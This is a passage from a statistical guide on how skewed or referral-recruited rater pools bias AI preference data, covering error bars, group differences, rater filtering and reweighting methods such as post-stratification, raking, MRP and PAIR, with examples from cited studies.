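
In practice, an analyst has to estimate the correlations from the referral log. Roch and Rohe tried this with simulated samples of 500 students from 29 large school networks. Their method greatly reduced the error for traits that divided the schools, such as race, and rarely increased it for the others. In some other simulations, it did better with 500 participants than the Volz–Heckathorn estimator did with 1,000. It also worked in a school with two strong divisions, even when the analyst modelled only the one related to the trait.

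That answers Goel and Salganik's pessimism, but only if the study recorded a variable that tracks the relevant division. It also doesn't correct bias. When Roch and Rohe let participants favour some contacts over others, every estimator they tried became badly biased, though their own still varied less.

Changing how people are recruited can help without any modelling. A company could keep the growth of each wave below the threshold, which for strong homophily means letting most people refer only one other person. It could also start more chains. The table's 630 people came from ten seeds and five waves. Starting with 42 independent seeds and stopping after three waves would also produce 630 people, but with strong homophily they would be worth 63 independent judgements instead of 22.

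Extra seeds help only if the company finds them in different places. If all 42 came from one recruiter's contacts, the pool would reflect that recruiter's circle, and its results would look more precise than they are.

### Checking the error bars

A developer can check a pool's precision with the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset at random from the old one, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. Repeating this a thousand times and recalculating the result each time shows how much the result would vary between pools. This estimate depends on the unit drawn. Drawing single ratings treats every rating as independent. Drawing whole raters, with all their ratings, accounts for each person's habits. Drawing whole referral trees, each made up of a seed and everyone recruited through that seed, also accounts for the similarity between friends.

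An invented pool has 10,000 ratings from 200 raters, who did 50 ratings each. The raters came through 20 referral trees of equal size. They judged an answer acceptable in half of the ratings. Two ratings have a correlation of 0.1 if they come from the same person and 0.02 if they come from different people in the same tree.

| Unit drawn | Expected standard error, in points | Independent ratings the pool appears to be worth |
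|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Whole raters | 1.2 | about 1,700 |
| Whole referral trees | 1.9 | about 670 |

The correlation of 0.02, though small, adds more to the variance than the raters' own habits do, because each rating shares its tree with 450 ratings by other people and only 49 by the same person. The error bars nearly quadruple between the rows here, so a difference of two points between two models could easily be chance. If they barely change, the developer can ignore clustering for that question.

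Drawing whole trees works poorly when there are only a few of them, and not at all when there is one. The tree bootstrap instead draws the seeds, then draws from each chosen seed's recruits, then from those people's recruits, and so on. Green, McCormick and Raftery (2020), in *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling*, proved that it gives the right uncertainty in very large samples if everyone recruits the same number of people.

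Rohe's simulations suggest more caution with samples of up to 1,000. The tree bootstrap's 90% intervals were wider than necessary when $\lambda$ was low and too narrow when it was high. The older single-line method was much worse, with intervals containing the true value as little as 10% of the time. A version that Rohe designed achieved its stated coverage in every setting, but the analyst has to specify which groups the network divides into.

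If most of a pool was recruited through one seed's referrals, it is safer to recruit a second, smaller pool from unrelated seeds and have both judge the same answers. If their results differ by much more than the error bars, the bars are too small or the two ways of recruiting reach people with different views.

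## Testing whether the skew changes the preference data

A skewed pool can still give the right result, so a developer needs to test whether the people it over-represents judge differently from others. The developer can have different groups judge the same answers and measure how much of the disagreement is between groups rather than within them. It can then vary the pool's make-up and see whether the trained model, or a ranking of models, changes.

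### Comparing groups on the same answers

Raters have to judge the same answers, because people who choose their own questions also affect which answers they rate. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models, mostly about topics of their own choosing. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. In the researchers' example, if men ask more about aliens and one model answers those questions poorly, men will rate that model lower even if they have the same tastes as women.

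DICES, the set of safety ratings that *AltRA-Test* used, avoids this problem. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and race. All rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. If a rater answered yes to any of the detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, which is far too few to compare groups on a single conversation.

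In one of these conversations, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters rated the conversation unsafe. A gap this wide would seldom arise by chance in any one conversation. But the researchers picked this one as an illustration, and a few such gaps would turn up among 350 conversations even if the groups never really differed.

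Homan and colleagues therefore analysed all the ratings together with those from a companion set of 990 conversations, whose raters included people in India. They used a multilevel model, which estimates how strict each rater is and how bad each conversation is as well as the differences between groups. Otherwise, one very strict rater could make a whole group look strict. Neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself, but combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem.

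Results for offensive language are similarly mixed. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate Reddit comments on a five-point scale and compared how different groups rated the same comments. Women's and men's ratings differed by a negligible 0.02 points. Black raters' scores were about 0.29 points higher than White raters'.

Each of these people gave about 50 ratings, which an auditor can't treat as independent. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that gender had no significant effect in its data on labelled tweets once the statistical model allowed for differences between individual tweets and annotators.

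### How much of the disagreement follows group lines

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each judgement into three parts. If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s judgement of item $i$, then

$$y_{ij} = c_i + \delta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $c_i$ is how a broad population sees the item, $\delta_{ij}$ is the shift that goes with the rater's demographic profile, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else about that rater on that occasion.

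Raters' demographics usually explain little of the variation in their ratings. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten sets of ratings of toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. Everything the datasets recorded about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance, while differences between the texts explained up to about 70%. The 10.6% figure came from a dataset that also recorded raters' attitudes and behaviour.

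These percentages depend on how much the texts differ. If some are vile and others harmless, differences between the texts explain most of the variance in ratings, and differences between raters can explain little. In one dataset on social bias, demographics explained 3.1% of all the variance but roughly 11% of the variance among people judging the same text. Wang and colleagues looked only at variation among people judging the same text, in three datasets. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of it, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7%. Two people from the same demographic group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups, compared with overall agreement of 63% to 71%.

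This looks like good news for skewed pools, but a small share of variance can go with a large difference between groups. Suppose that two groups of equal size differ by $d$ in the proportion who call an answer offensive, and that opinion overall is evenly split. The variance between the groups is $(d/2)^2$ and the total variance of a yes-or-no judgement is 1/4, so the trait explains

$$\frac{(d/2)^2}{1/4} = d^2$$

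The next table compares this share with the error in a pool that takes 80% of its members from one of the groups.

| Difference between the groups | Share of variance explained | Error in the pool's result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.25% | 1.5 points |
| 13 points | 1.7% | 3.9 points |
| 20 points | 4% | 6 points |
| 25 points | 6.25% | 7.5 points |

In the third row, which is the earlier example of the offensive remark, group membership explains only 4% of the variance, yet the skewed pool is off by six points. A small gap in agreement can likewise reflect a large difference between groups. With two equal groups, the gap also equals $d^2$, so a gap of 3.1 points would correspond to a typical difference of almost 18 points between them. These conversions are rough because real datasets have more groups and less even splits.

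Averaging many ratings largely cancels out differences between individuals, but not differences between groups. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they asked nine language models to predict human judgements. Giving a model information about a rater's background barely improved its predictions of that rater's own answers, with accuracy rising from 58.7% to 58.8%. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all the raters of each item, the background information raised the correlation with the real average from 0.43 to 0.54. Some of this gain may come simply from varying the input. Without background information, a model gets the same input for every rater of an item, so its averaged prediction tends to fall at one extreme or the other, while varied profiles produce intermediate averages.

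The remainder, $\varepsilon$, includes both stable personal opinion and inconsistency. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. An auditor can separate opinion from inconsistency only by showing some raters the same item again.

### Changing the pool and seeing what moves

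A developer who uses ratings to choose between models can test whether the makeup of the rater pool affects the results without training a model. Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific in late 2023, and set up 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not fill the sample. Participants rated up to four opening answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers then ranked the 21 models using everyone's ratings and again for separate groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only people in the United States were counted, one of Meta's Llama models fell seven places in Asia, and one of Mistral's models rose seven places in Africa.

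Some of this movement is probably noise, because random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings, and any of the top ten models had a fair chance of doing well. A fairer test compares pools of the same size. Kirk and colleagues drew panels of 100 people from their census-matched US sample, let each panel pick its favourite model and calculated how satisfied other people would be with that choice. Panels of men chose worse models for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels did. Panels of White people chose slightly better models for the whole sample but worse ones for people who weren't White, so a developer who checked only the overall average would have preferred the all-White panels.

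No panel could have chosen a model that everyone preferred, because even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when people compared it with three others.

To see whether the mix of raters changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to train on feedback from different people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. The researchers trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, then had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

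Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' feedback scored about 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between using women's ratings and men's.

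But all seven models learned from the same raters. Their agreement shows that the effect doesn't depend on one model's design, but it is only weak evidence that another few hundred women and men would produce the same gap.

Political feedback can have a much larger effect. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) used survey data to simulate two audiences, one 90% Democratic and the other 90% Republican. They trained a copy of the same model on each audience's feedback, then tested both copies on 160 new questions that sharply divide the parties. The copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions for a small Qwen model, 21% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

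The researchers designed this as a stress test, with extreme audiences, divisive questions and simulated users. Gentler training produced differences on only 3% to 4% of the questions for the two models they tried. But two smaller experiments are directly relevant to recruitment. In one, more feedback from the same skewed audience made the skew in the model worse. When the researchers raised the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 without changing the political mix, the share of questions that the copies answered differently rose from 21% to 33%.

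In the other experiment, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The share of answers that differed fell from 32% to 17% when half the feedback came from that population, and to 4% when all of it did. The 4% is also a rough estimate of how much two copies differ when their audiences have the same make-up, though the researchers ran each condition only once.

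### When the choice of answers hides the difference

Swapping one pool of raters for another may not change the preference data, because the raters never saw answers they would disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on faith, and others would want a secular one. Religious and non-religious raters may well choose the same reply if all the candidates are secular.

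The researchers had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to reflect different values, such as tradition or secular reasoning, and their preferences varied widely within every country. But the answers 21 language models gave to the same prompts in English fitted only 41% of the participants' preferences. Four answers drawn from a model in the usual way included one with traditional values 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

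The narrow choice of answers also affected training. Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM to try to teach models each of four kinds of values. Models trained on PRISM's original answers hardly changed, and beat the untrained ones about as often as chance would predict. Models trained on deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge picked the preferred answers in both cases, so the experiment isolates the effect of the answers offered but doesn't test real raters. Still, a developer who finds no difference between two pools of raters should check whether the answers differed in ways the groups might care about.

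The team then built a preference dataset, Community Alignment, on this principle. It has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how groups rated the same answers, whereas each prompt in PRISM had only one rater. Zhang and colleagues also balanced part of the pool by age, gender and ethnicity, but avoided calling that part "representative" because, unlike their YouGov survey, it was not also matched on education and region.

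### Why demographics can miss a skew

Demographics matter more for some questions than for others. Hu and Collier found that the information in a US election survey explained 72% of the variance in respondents' presidential votes, compared with at most 10.6% for any of the rating tasks. The survey also covered attitudes and behaviour, so the 72% doesn't reflect age, sex and race alone. *Beyond Consensus* reviews research that found people's backgrounds don't consistently explain how they judge whether two words have similar meanings. Most rater pools judge a mixture of such tasks, and an average across them can hide a large effect on the few contested items.

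Differences between groups can also cancel out in the average. If one group is 20 percentage points more likely than another to object to half of the answers and 20 points less likely to object to the rest, their overall rates will be identical. But a reward model learns from each comparison separately, so a pool with too many members of the first group will bias it on both halves. An auditor should therefore check the size of the gaps on individual items, after allowing for chance, as well as the average.

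Asking raters more detailed questions about themselves can explain more of the variation in their responses. In *iNews* (2025), a study of emotional reactions to news, the content alone explained 13.1% of the variance in how stirred up people felt. Adding detailed personal variables raised this to 28.6%. A model that allowed for each person's own tendencies reached 31.7%, so in this study even a long questionnaire missed some of the differences between people, but not much.

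Referral networks can concentrate traits that a short demographic form leaves out, so if raters were recruited by referral, the auditor should also repeat the comparison with raters grouped by referral tree instead of by demographics.

Another common idea is to hire new raters who supply no training data and see whether they prefer the same answers. Agreement would show that the result doesn't depend on the particular people hired first. But if both groups came through the same channels, they could share the same skew and agree with each other while differing from the public, so the new raters need to come through different channels.

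The two pools should also work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distressing material could push many raters' judgements in the same direction. They have no data yet, but if they are right, two pools with the same kinds of people could disagree because their workloads differ.

### Separating carelessness from an unusual opinion

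Developers usually remove some raters before using the data, and this can change the pool's views as much as recruitment does. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions between ratings that the same person gave to very similar items in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, 36% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

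Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. The inconsistent raters were more lenient than the others, whereas random answers in both directions should have left most clear majorities intact. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract presents a shift of this size as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would move the average by only about half as much if everyone had rated the same number of prompts.

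It isn't clear that the stricter verdicts are better. A person who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while the ratings of someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary more, so strict raters may score as more consistent because of how consistency is measured. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody knows yet whether this filtering improves a reward model. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the pool's demographics might look much the same after filtering even though its verdicts had changed.

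The DICES team's filter did change the demographics of its rater pool. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their tables show that 14 of the 19 were men, which turned an evenly split pool into one that was 55% women. They removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. The 19 may all have been careless, but according to Homan and colleagues, unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was one of the signs that led the team to inspect someone's work, so raters with unusual opinions were more likely to have their work inspected.

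Screening for agreement with experts can narrow a pool in the same way. In DICES, Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters about 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the experts said unsafe while most raters said safe. A developer who kept only the raters closest to the experts would have an unusually strict pool, which is fine for applying the experts' standards but not for showing what the public thinks.

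Screening applicants by how often they agree with researchers can strongly favor people who share the researchers' outlook. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a cut-off of about 75% agreement. Suppose that half the applicants share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 80% of questions, while the other half are just as careful but agree on 70%. On a 20-question test with a strict 75% cut-off, about 80% of the first half and 42% of the second would pass, so the like-minded would make up 66% of the pool. A 100-question test would measure each applicant more accurately but make the pool less varied, raising the like-minded share to 85%.

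Keeping only the answers that everyone agrees on can also make training less effective. When Ali and colleagues trained models only on answers whose raters all gave the same score, toxicity fell by about 4 points, compared with 24 when they used every rating. Raters had disagreed on 85% of the answers, so the filter removed most of the data, which may explain much of the difference. Averaging and majority vote both leave one score per answer, but averaging reduced toxicity by 23 points and majority vote by 16, so some of the useful information was evidently in the disagreement.

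Clear-cut items are a better test of care, because someone who isn't reading will get them wrong, while someone with unusual views will usually get them right and differ from others only on contested items. The developer should also publish the main results with and without the people it removed. Not every contradiction is a sign of carelessness, though. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who passed attention checks and answered unambiguous items consistently still contradicted themselves on others, and suggest that people often form an opinion only when asked. Much of the public would presumably do the same, so a pool of only people with firm opinions would make public opinion look more settled than it is.

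## Reweighting a skewed pool, and what weights cannot repair

A developer who finds that over-represented groups judge differently can recruit more people from the under-represented groups or give more weight to the ratings of those already in the pool. Weighting costs almost nothing, and pollsters do it routinely, but AI developers mostly don't. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter tell their students that machine learning researchers typically leave unrepresentative samples uncorrected, partly because a large labelling project has only about three ratings on each of thousands of items.

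### Post-stratification

The simplest method sorts raters into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree, and compares the pool with the target population. If cell $c$ makes up a share $P_c$ of the population and $S_c$ of the pool, each rater in it gets the weight

$$w_c = \frac{P_c}{S_c}$$

The weighted result is the sum of each cell's average multiplied by that cell's share of the population. To calculate it, the developer needs to know which cell each rater belongs to and each cell's population share, which usually comes from a census or a large survey.

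Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters is 80% group A and 20% group B, while the population is split evenly between them. In both the pool and the population, 70% of A members and 40% of B members prefer answer X. Without weights, the share of raters who prefer X is 64%. Post-stratification gives each A member a weight of 0.625 and each B member a weight of 2.5, which changes the estimate to 55%, the true share in the population.

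This correction reduces precision. Two hundred people now account for half of the result, so the pool's effective size is 640 by Kish's formula, and the typical random error rises from about 1.5 points to 2. That increase is small compared with the nine points of bias removed. But if A and B members had judged alike, weighting would have added random error without removing any bias. Analysts often trim large weights as a compromise. If each B member counts only twice as much as each A member, the effective size rises to 900, but the result is 60% and some of the bias remains.

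Each group's share of the pool should be its share of the judgements, not of the people. If the B members made only 10% of the judgements, weights based on headcount would give them 31% of the total weight instead of 50%.

Post-stratification usually fails because some cells have too few raters. Three age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and ten countries make 240 cells, so a pool of 1,000 would have about four people in each even if spread evenly. An empty cell has no average to weight. The analyst can merge it with a neighbouring cell, but this assumes that the missing people would judge as the people in that cell do.

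### Recruits who differ from the rest of their group

Now suppose that A members referred most of the B members in the pool and picked friends who think as they do. In the population, 40% of B members still prefer X, but in the pool 55% do. The raw figure is 67% and the weighted figure is 62.5%, while the truth is still 55%. Weighting has removed 4.5 points of error and left 7.5. In general, the error that remains after post-stratification is

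$$\sum_c P_c\,(\text{pool average in } c - \text{population average in } c)$$

This is guaranteed to be zero only if, within each cell, the people in the pool judge like those outside it. In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) call a condition of this kind transportability. Referral threatens this condition because people choose whom to refer within cells as well as between them.

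Weighting can even increase the error by giving more influence to the least typical people in the pool. If 80% of the referred B members preferred X, the raw figure would be 72% and the weighted figure 75%.

This problem doesn't show up in a demographic table, because the weighted pool is exactly half A and half B in all of these cases. A better check is to compare the B members who came by referral with those who applied on their own. A large gap suggests the problem is present, but a small one is only mildly reassuring because both groups chose to join.

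### Raking, regression and selection models

The other common methods make different use of population data, but they depend on similar assumptions.

Raking needs only the population's total for each trait, such as the share of women and the share of graduates, and not the share of women who are graduates. The analyst multiplies each person's weight by

$$\frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's current weighted share of the pool}}$$

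first for sex, then for education, and so on. Correcting education may upset the balance of the sexes, so the analyst repeats the cycle until all the totals match. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, describe raking as the standard method at the Pew Research Center, where they worked, and at many other public pollsters.

Raking can match the population's total for each trait and still leave the combinations of traits badly wrong. Suppose that young graduates, young non-graduates, older graduates and older non-graduates each make up a quarter of the population. A pool with 40% young graduates, 40% older non-graduates and 10% of each of the other groups has the right shares of young people and graduates, so raking leaves every weight at 1. An analyst who knows how common each combination is in the population can also rake on pairs of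 traits, as Mercer and colleagues did.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) deals with thin cells by modelling them. The analyst fits a model in which the chance of preferring X depends on effects for age, education, country and so on, and pulls the effects of small groups toward the overall average. If $\hat{p}_j$ is the model's prediction for cell $j$ and $N_j$ is the number of people in that cell of the population, the estimate is

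$$\frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{p}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

This method requires a separate model for each question and population counts for every combination of traits, or cell. Its estimate for an empty cell is a guess based on other cells. It also pulls small groups toward the average. Suppose three people in a cell all prefer X, compared with 60% of the pool. If the model gives the average the weight of 20 raters, its estimate for the cell is 65%. This protects against flukes, but it makes a small group with unusual views look more like everyone else than it is.

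Selection-propensity weights try to recover each person's chance of joining. The analyst combines the pool with a reference sample, ideally a random one, and fits a model that predicts which of the two a person came from. If $q_i$ is the predicted chance that person $i$ came from the pool, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1-q_i}{q_i}$$

A person whose profile is nine times as common in the pool as in the reference sample gets a weight of 1/9, and a person whose profile is nine times as common in the reference sample gets a weight of 9. One rater can therefore count 81 times as much as another, which makes the results unstable. The method also needs individual records from both samples that cover the same traits. The degree weights in respondent-driven sampling are similar but simpler, with a person's number of acquaintances as the only predictor.

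Software such as the R package *nonprobsvy* (2025) makes propensity weighting and related methods easy to run. Doubly robust methods combine a model of who joins with a model of how people judge, and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. But if both models omit the trait that matters, combining them doesn't help. The 2025 paper *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* states that nobody can correct a biased sample using the sample alone.

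### Weights in training

When a developer trains a reward model, the most direct place for the weights is the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Normally every comparison counts equally. If $r_i^+$ is the score of the answer that the rater preferred in comparison $i$ and $r_i^-$ the score of the other answer, the weighted version is

$$-\frac{\sum_i w_i \log \sigma(r_i^+ - r_i^-)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

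where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability. In the first example, the raw data would give X a lead of about 0.58 in the reward model's scores, and the weighted data would reduce this to the correct 0.20. With the referred B members, weighting would reduce the lead from 0.71 only to 0.51. Direct preference optimization also learns from one comparison at a time, so the same weights can go into its loss.

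Weighting is harder when each pair of answers gets few ratings. If three people judge each pair and 20% of the pool is B, about half of the pairs (0.8³, or 51%) will have no rating from a B member. The weights can then balance the dataset as a whole but not each pair. Balancing the whole dataset works if the reward model can generalize from the pairs that B members did judge, so B members should see the same mix of prompts as everyone else. If they mostly judged code, the weights would make training emphasize code as well as B members' preferences.

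A developer who reduces each pair's ratings to a majority verdict before applying weights discards the minority's votes, and weighting the verdicts afterward cannot recover them.

### Copying records

Developers can get much the same effect without changing the loss by copying the records of under-represented raters. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, with a method called Population-Aligned Instance Replication. The method computes post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a convenient constant and rounds each result to a whole number, which is how many times the record appears. For the example weights of 0.625 and 2.5, multiplying by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so every B member's record appears four times.

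Rounding can undo small corrections, since weights of 1 and 1.4 both round to 1. Multiplying by 5 first would keep the ratio but make the dataset at least five times as large. Copies also add no new people, so an analyst who treats them as separate judgements will get error bars that are too narrow.

To test the method, Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 tweets and the share of 12 real annotators who had called each one offensive. They invented a population that was half type A and half type B. Type A people were less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B people were more likely, by the same margin. The researchers varied this margin from 5 to 30 percentage points and simulated four sets of labels.

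| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed, same size | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset five times and tested it on 500 other tweets. They mainly measured the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of real annotators who had called it offensive. Both skewed datasets gave larger gaps than the representative one, and the difference grew with the margin between the two types. The adjusted dataset did about as well as the representative one at every margin.

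A common accuracy score, F1, hardly differed between the four datasets. F1 depends only on whether the model's yes-or-no answer matches the label, so a probability can move from 80% to 60% without changing the score. A developer who checked only F1 would have concluded that the skew did no harm.

PAIR did not help with hate speech, which was rarer, except on the tweets that had divided the annotators. Eckman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of positive labels. The test's benchmark may also have contributed. If 5% of real annotators called a tweet hateful and the margin was 20 points, type A people would do so 0% of the time and type B people 25%, for an average of 12.5%. The test compared the model's predictions with the real annotators' 5%, so it would penalize a model that had learned the invented population's views perfectly.

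The more important limitation is that the researchers made the skewed pool by deleting type B labels at random. The labels that remained were therefore typical of type B, a condition that referral breaks. The experiment shows that copying works when the labels in each cell are typical of their group, but it could not show what happens when they are not.

### Weighting a leaderboard

A developer who only wants to compare finished models can weight the final scores instead of the individual judgements. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models that is weighted this way. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, spread over 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Participants talked to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice, then said which was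 better on five criteria. The 119,890 judgements come to about one conversation per person, so a few busy raters could not dominate the results.

The analysis gives each AI model an overall skill $\theta$ plus an adjustment $u_g$ for each demographic group $g$ that likes it more or less than average. The published score is based on

$$\theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\sum_g P_g\,u_g$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the population within its own trait. Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over. A leaderboard whose voters were mostly young would therefore have overrated it.

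All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to them. The company benefits if developers conclude that they need large samples sorted by demographics. It has released the data, so others can check the analysis.

The formula adds up the traits one at a time, so it would miss a preference specific to older Black voters, for example. It also leaves out gender, education and social class. Petrova and colleagues describe the population shares as census data, but the US census does not record party affiliation, so the political shares must come from another source.

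Even this dataset has few votes per pair of models once it is divided into demographic groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later version with 174,000 votes and kept only 15 models so that every group would have enough comparisons. The smallest ethnic group still supplied 1,392 votes, an average of about 13 for each pair of models.

Everyone in HUMAINE had also joined Prolific, and people who join Prolific may differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares how a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one answered a survey about AI. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. HUMAINE's weights adjust for politics but not for experience with AI, which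 could easily affect what people want from a chatbot.

### How much bias weighting removes

Nobody knows the public's true preference between two chatbot answers, so weighting is hard to test on preference data. Opinion researchers can test it on facts that government surveys measure well, such as how many people smoke or vote.

Mercer and colleagues compared raking, propensity weighting and matching on more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that sell opt-in samples. Matching keeps only the respondents who most resemble members of a reference sample. Across 24 questions, the unweighted samples were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region reduced this to about 7.6. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6 at best, about 30% less than without weighting.

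The choice of traits mattered much more than the choice of method. Complicated methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The raw samples were off by 22.3 points on political engagement. Weighting on demographics alone removed only 2.9 of those points, while weighting on both demographic and political traits removed 11.7. For personal finances, adding the political traits made the estimates slightly worse. A developer should therefore choose traits that could affect both whether someone joins the pool and how they rate. For chatbot answers, these might include experience with AI or trust in technology companies.

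Interviewing more people hardly helped. With raking on all the traits, going from 2,000 people to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

These figures may understate how much demographic weights can improve a rater pool, because the companies had already filled demographic quotas and their samples were fairly balanced before weighting. A pool that is 80% software engineers has more obvious imbalances to correct.

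Pew repeated the exercise in 2021 with three opt-in samples and three panels recruited at random by post. Its slides show that Pew weighted each sample on 12 variables, including volunteering, internet use, religion and party. According to Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, the weighted opt-in samples were still off by 5.8 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the random panels. Among people under 30 and among Hispanic adults, the opt-in error was about 11 points.

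Much of that error seems to have come from people who weren't answering honestly. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random panels. Among opt-in respondents who gave their ethnicity as Hispanic, 19% did. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making such samples representative assume the answers are accurate. If a group is scarce and many of its supposed members are careless or lying, a large weight multiplies their answers along with the real ones.

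Other research mostly agrees. Langer Research lists eight studies, published from 2016 to 2025, in which statistical adjustments did not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate. But Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a survey firm that sells both random and opt-in samples, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random samples should no longer be considered the gold standard. Pew's results give them some support on one question. All three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within one point. Errors like these will carry over into any weights a developer bases on a random survey.

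### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error of any sample, random or not. It is closely related to the covariance formula in the background section, but it uses who actually joined instead of each person's chance of joining. If $n$ people out of a population of $N$ are in the pool, then

$$\text{pool average} - \text{population average} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma$$

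Across the whole population, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of judgements and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the pool and the judgement.

Suppose that a developer has 10,000 raters from a population of 250 million, opinion is evenly split, and the correlation is only 0.0005. The square root is about 158 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, so the error is about 4 percentage points. The size of a random sample that would typically do as badly is

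$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{N-n}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

which is 160 people. Unlike Kish's formula, this one counts bias as well as variance.

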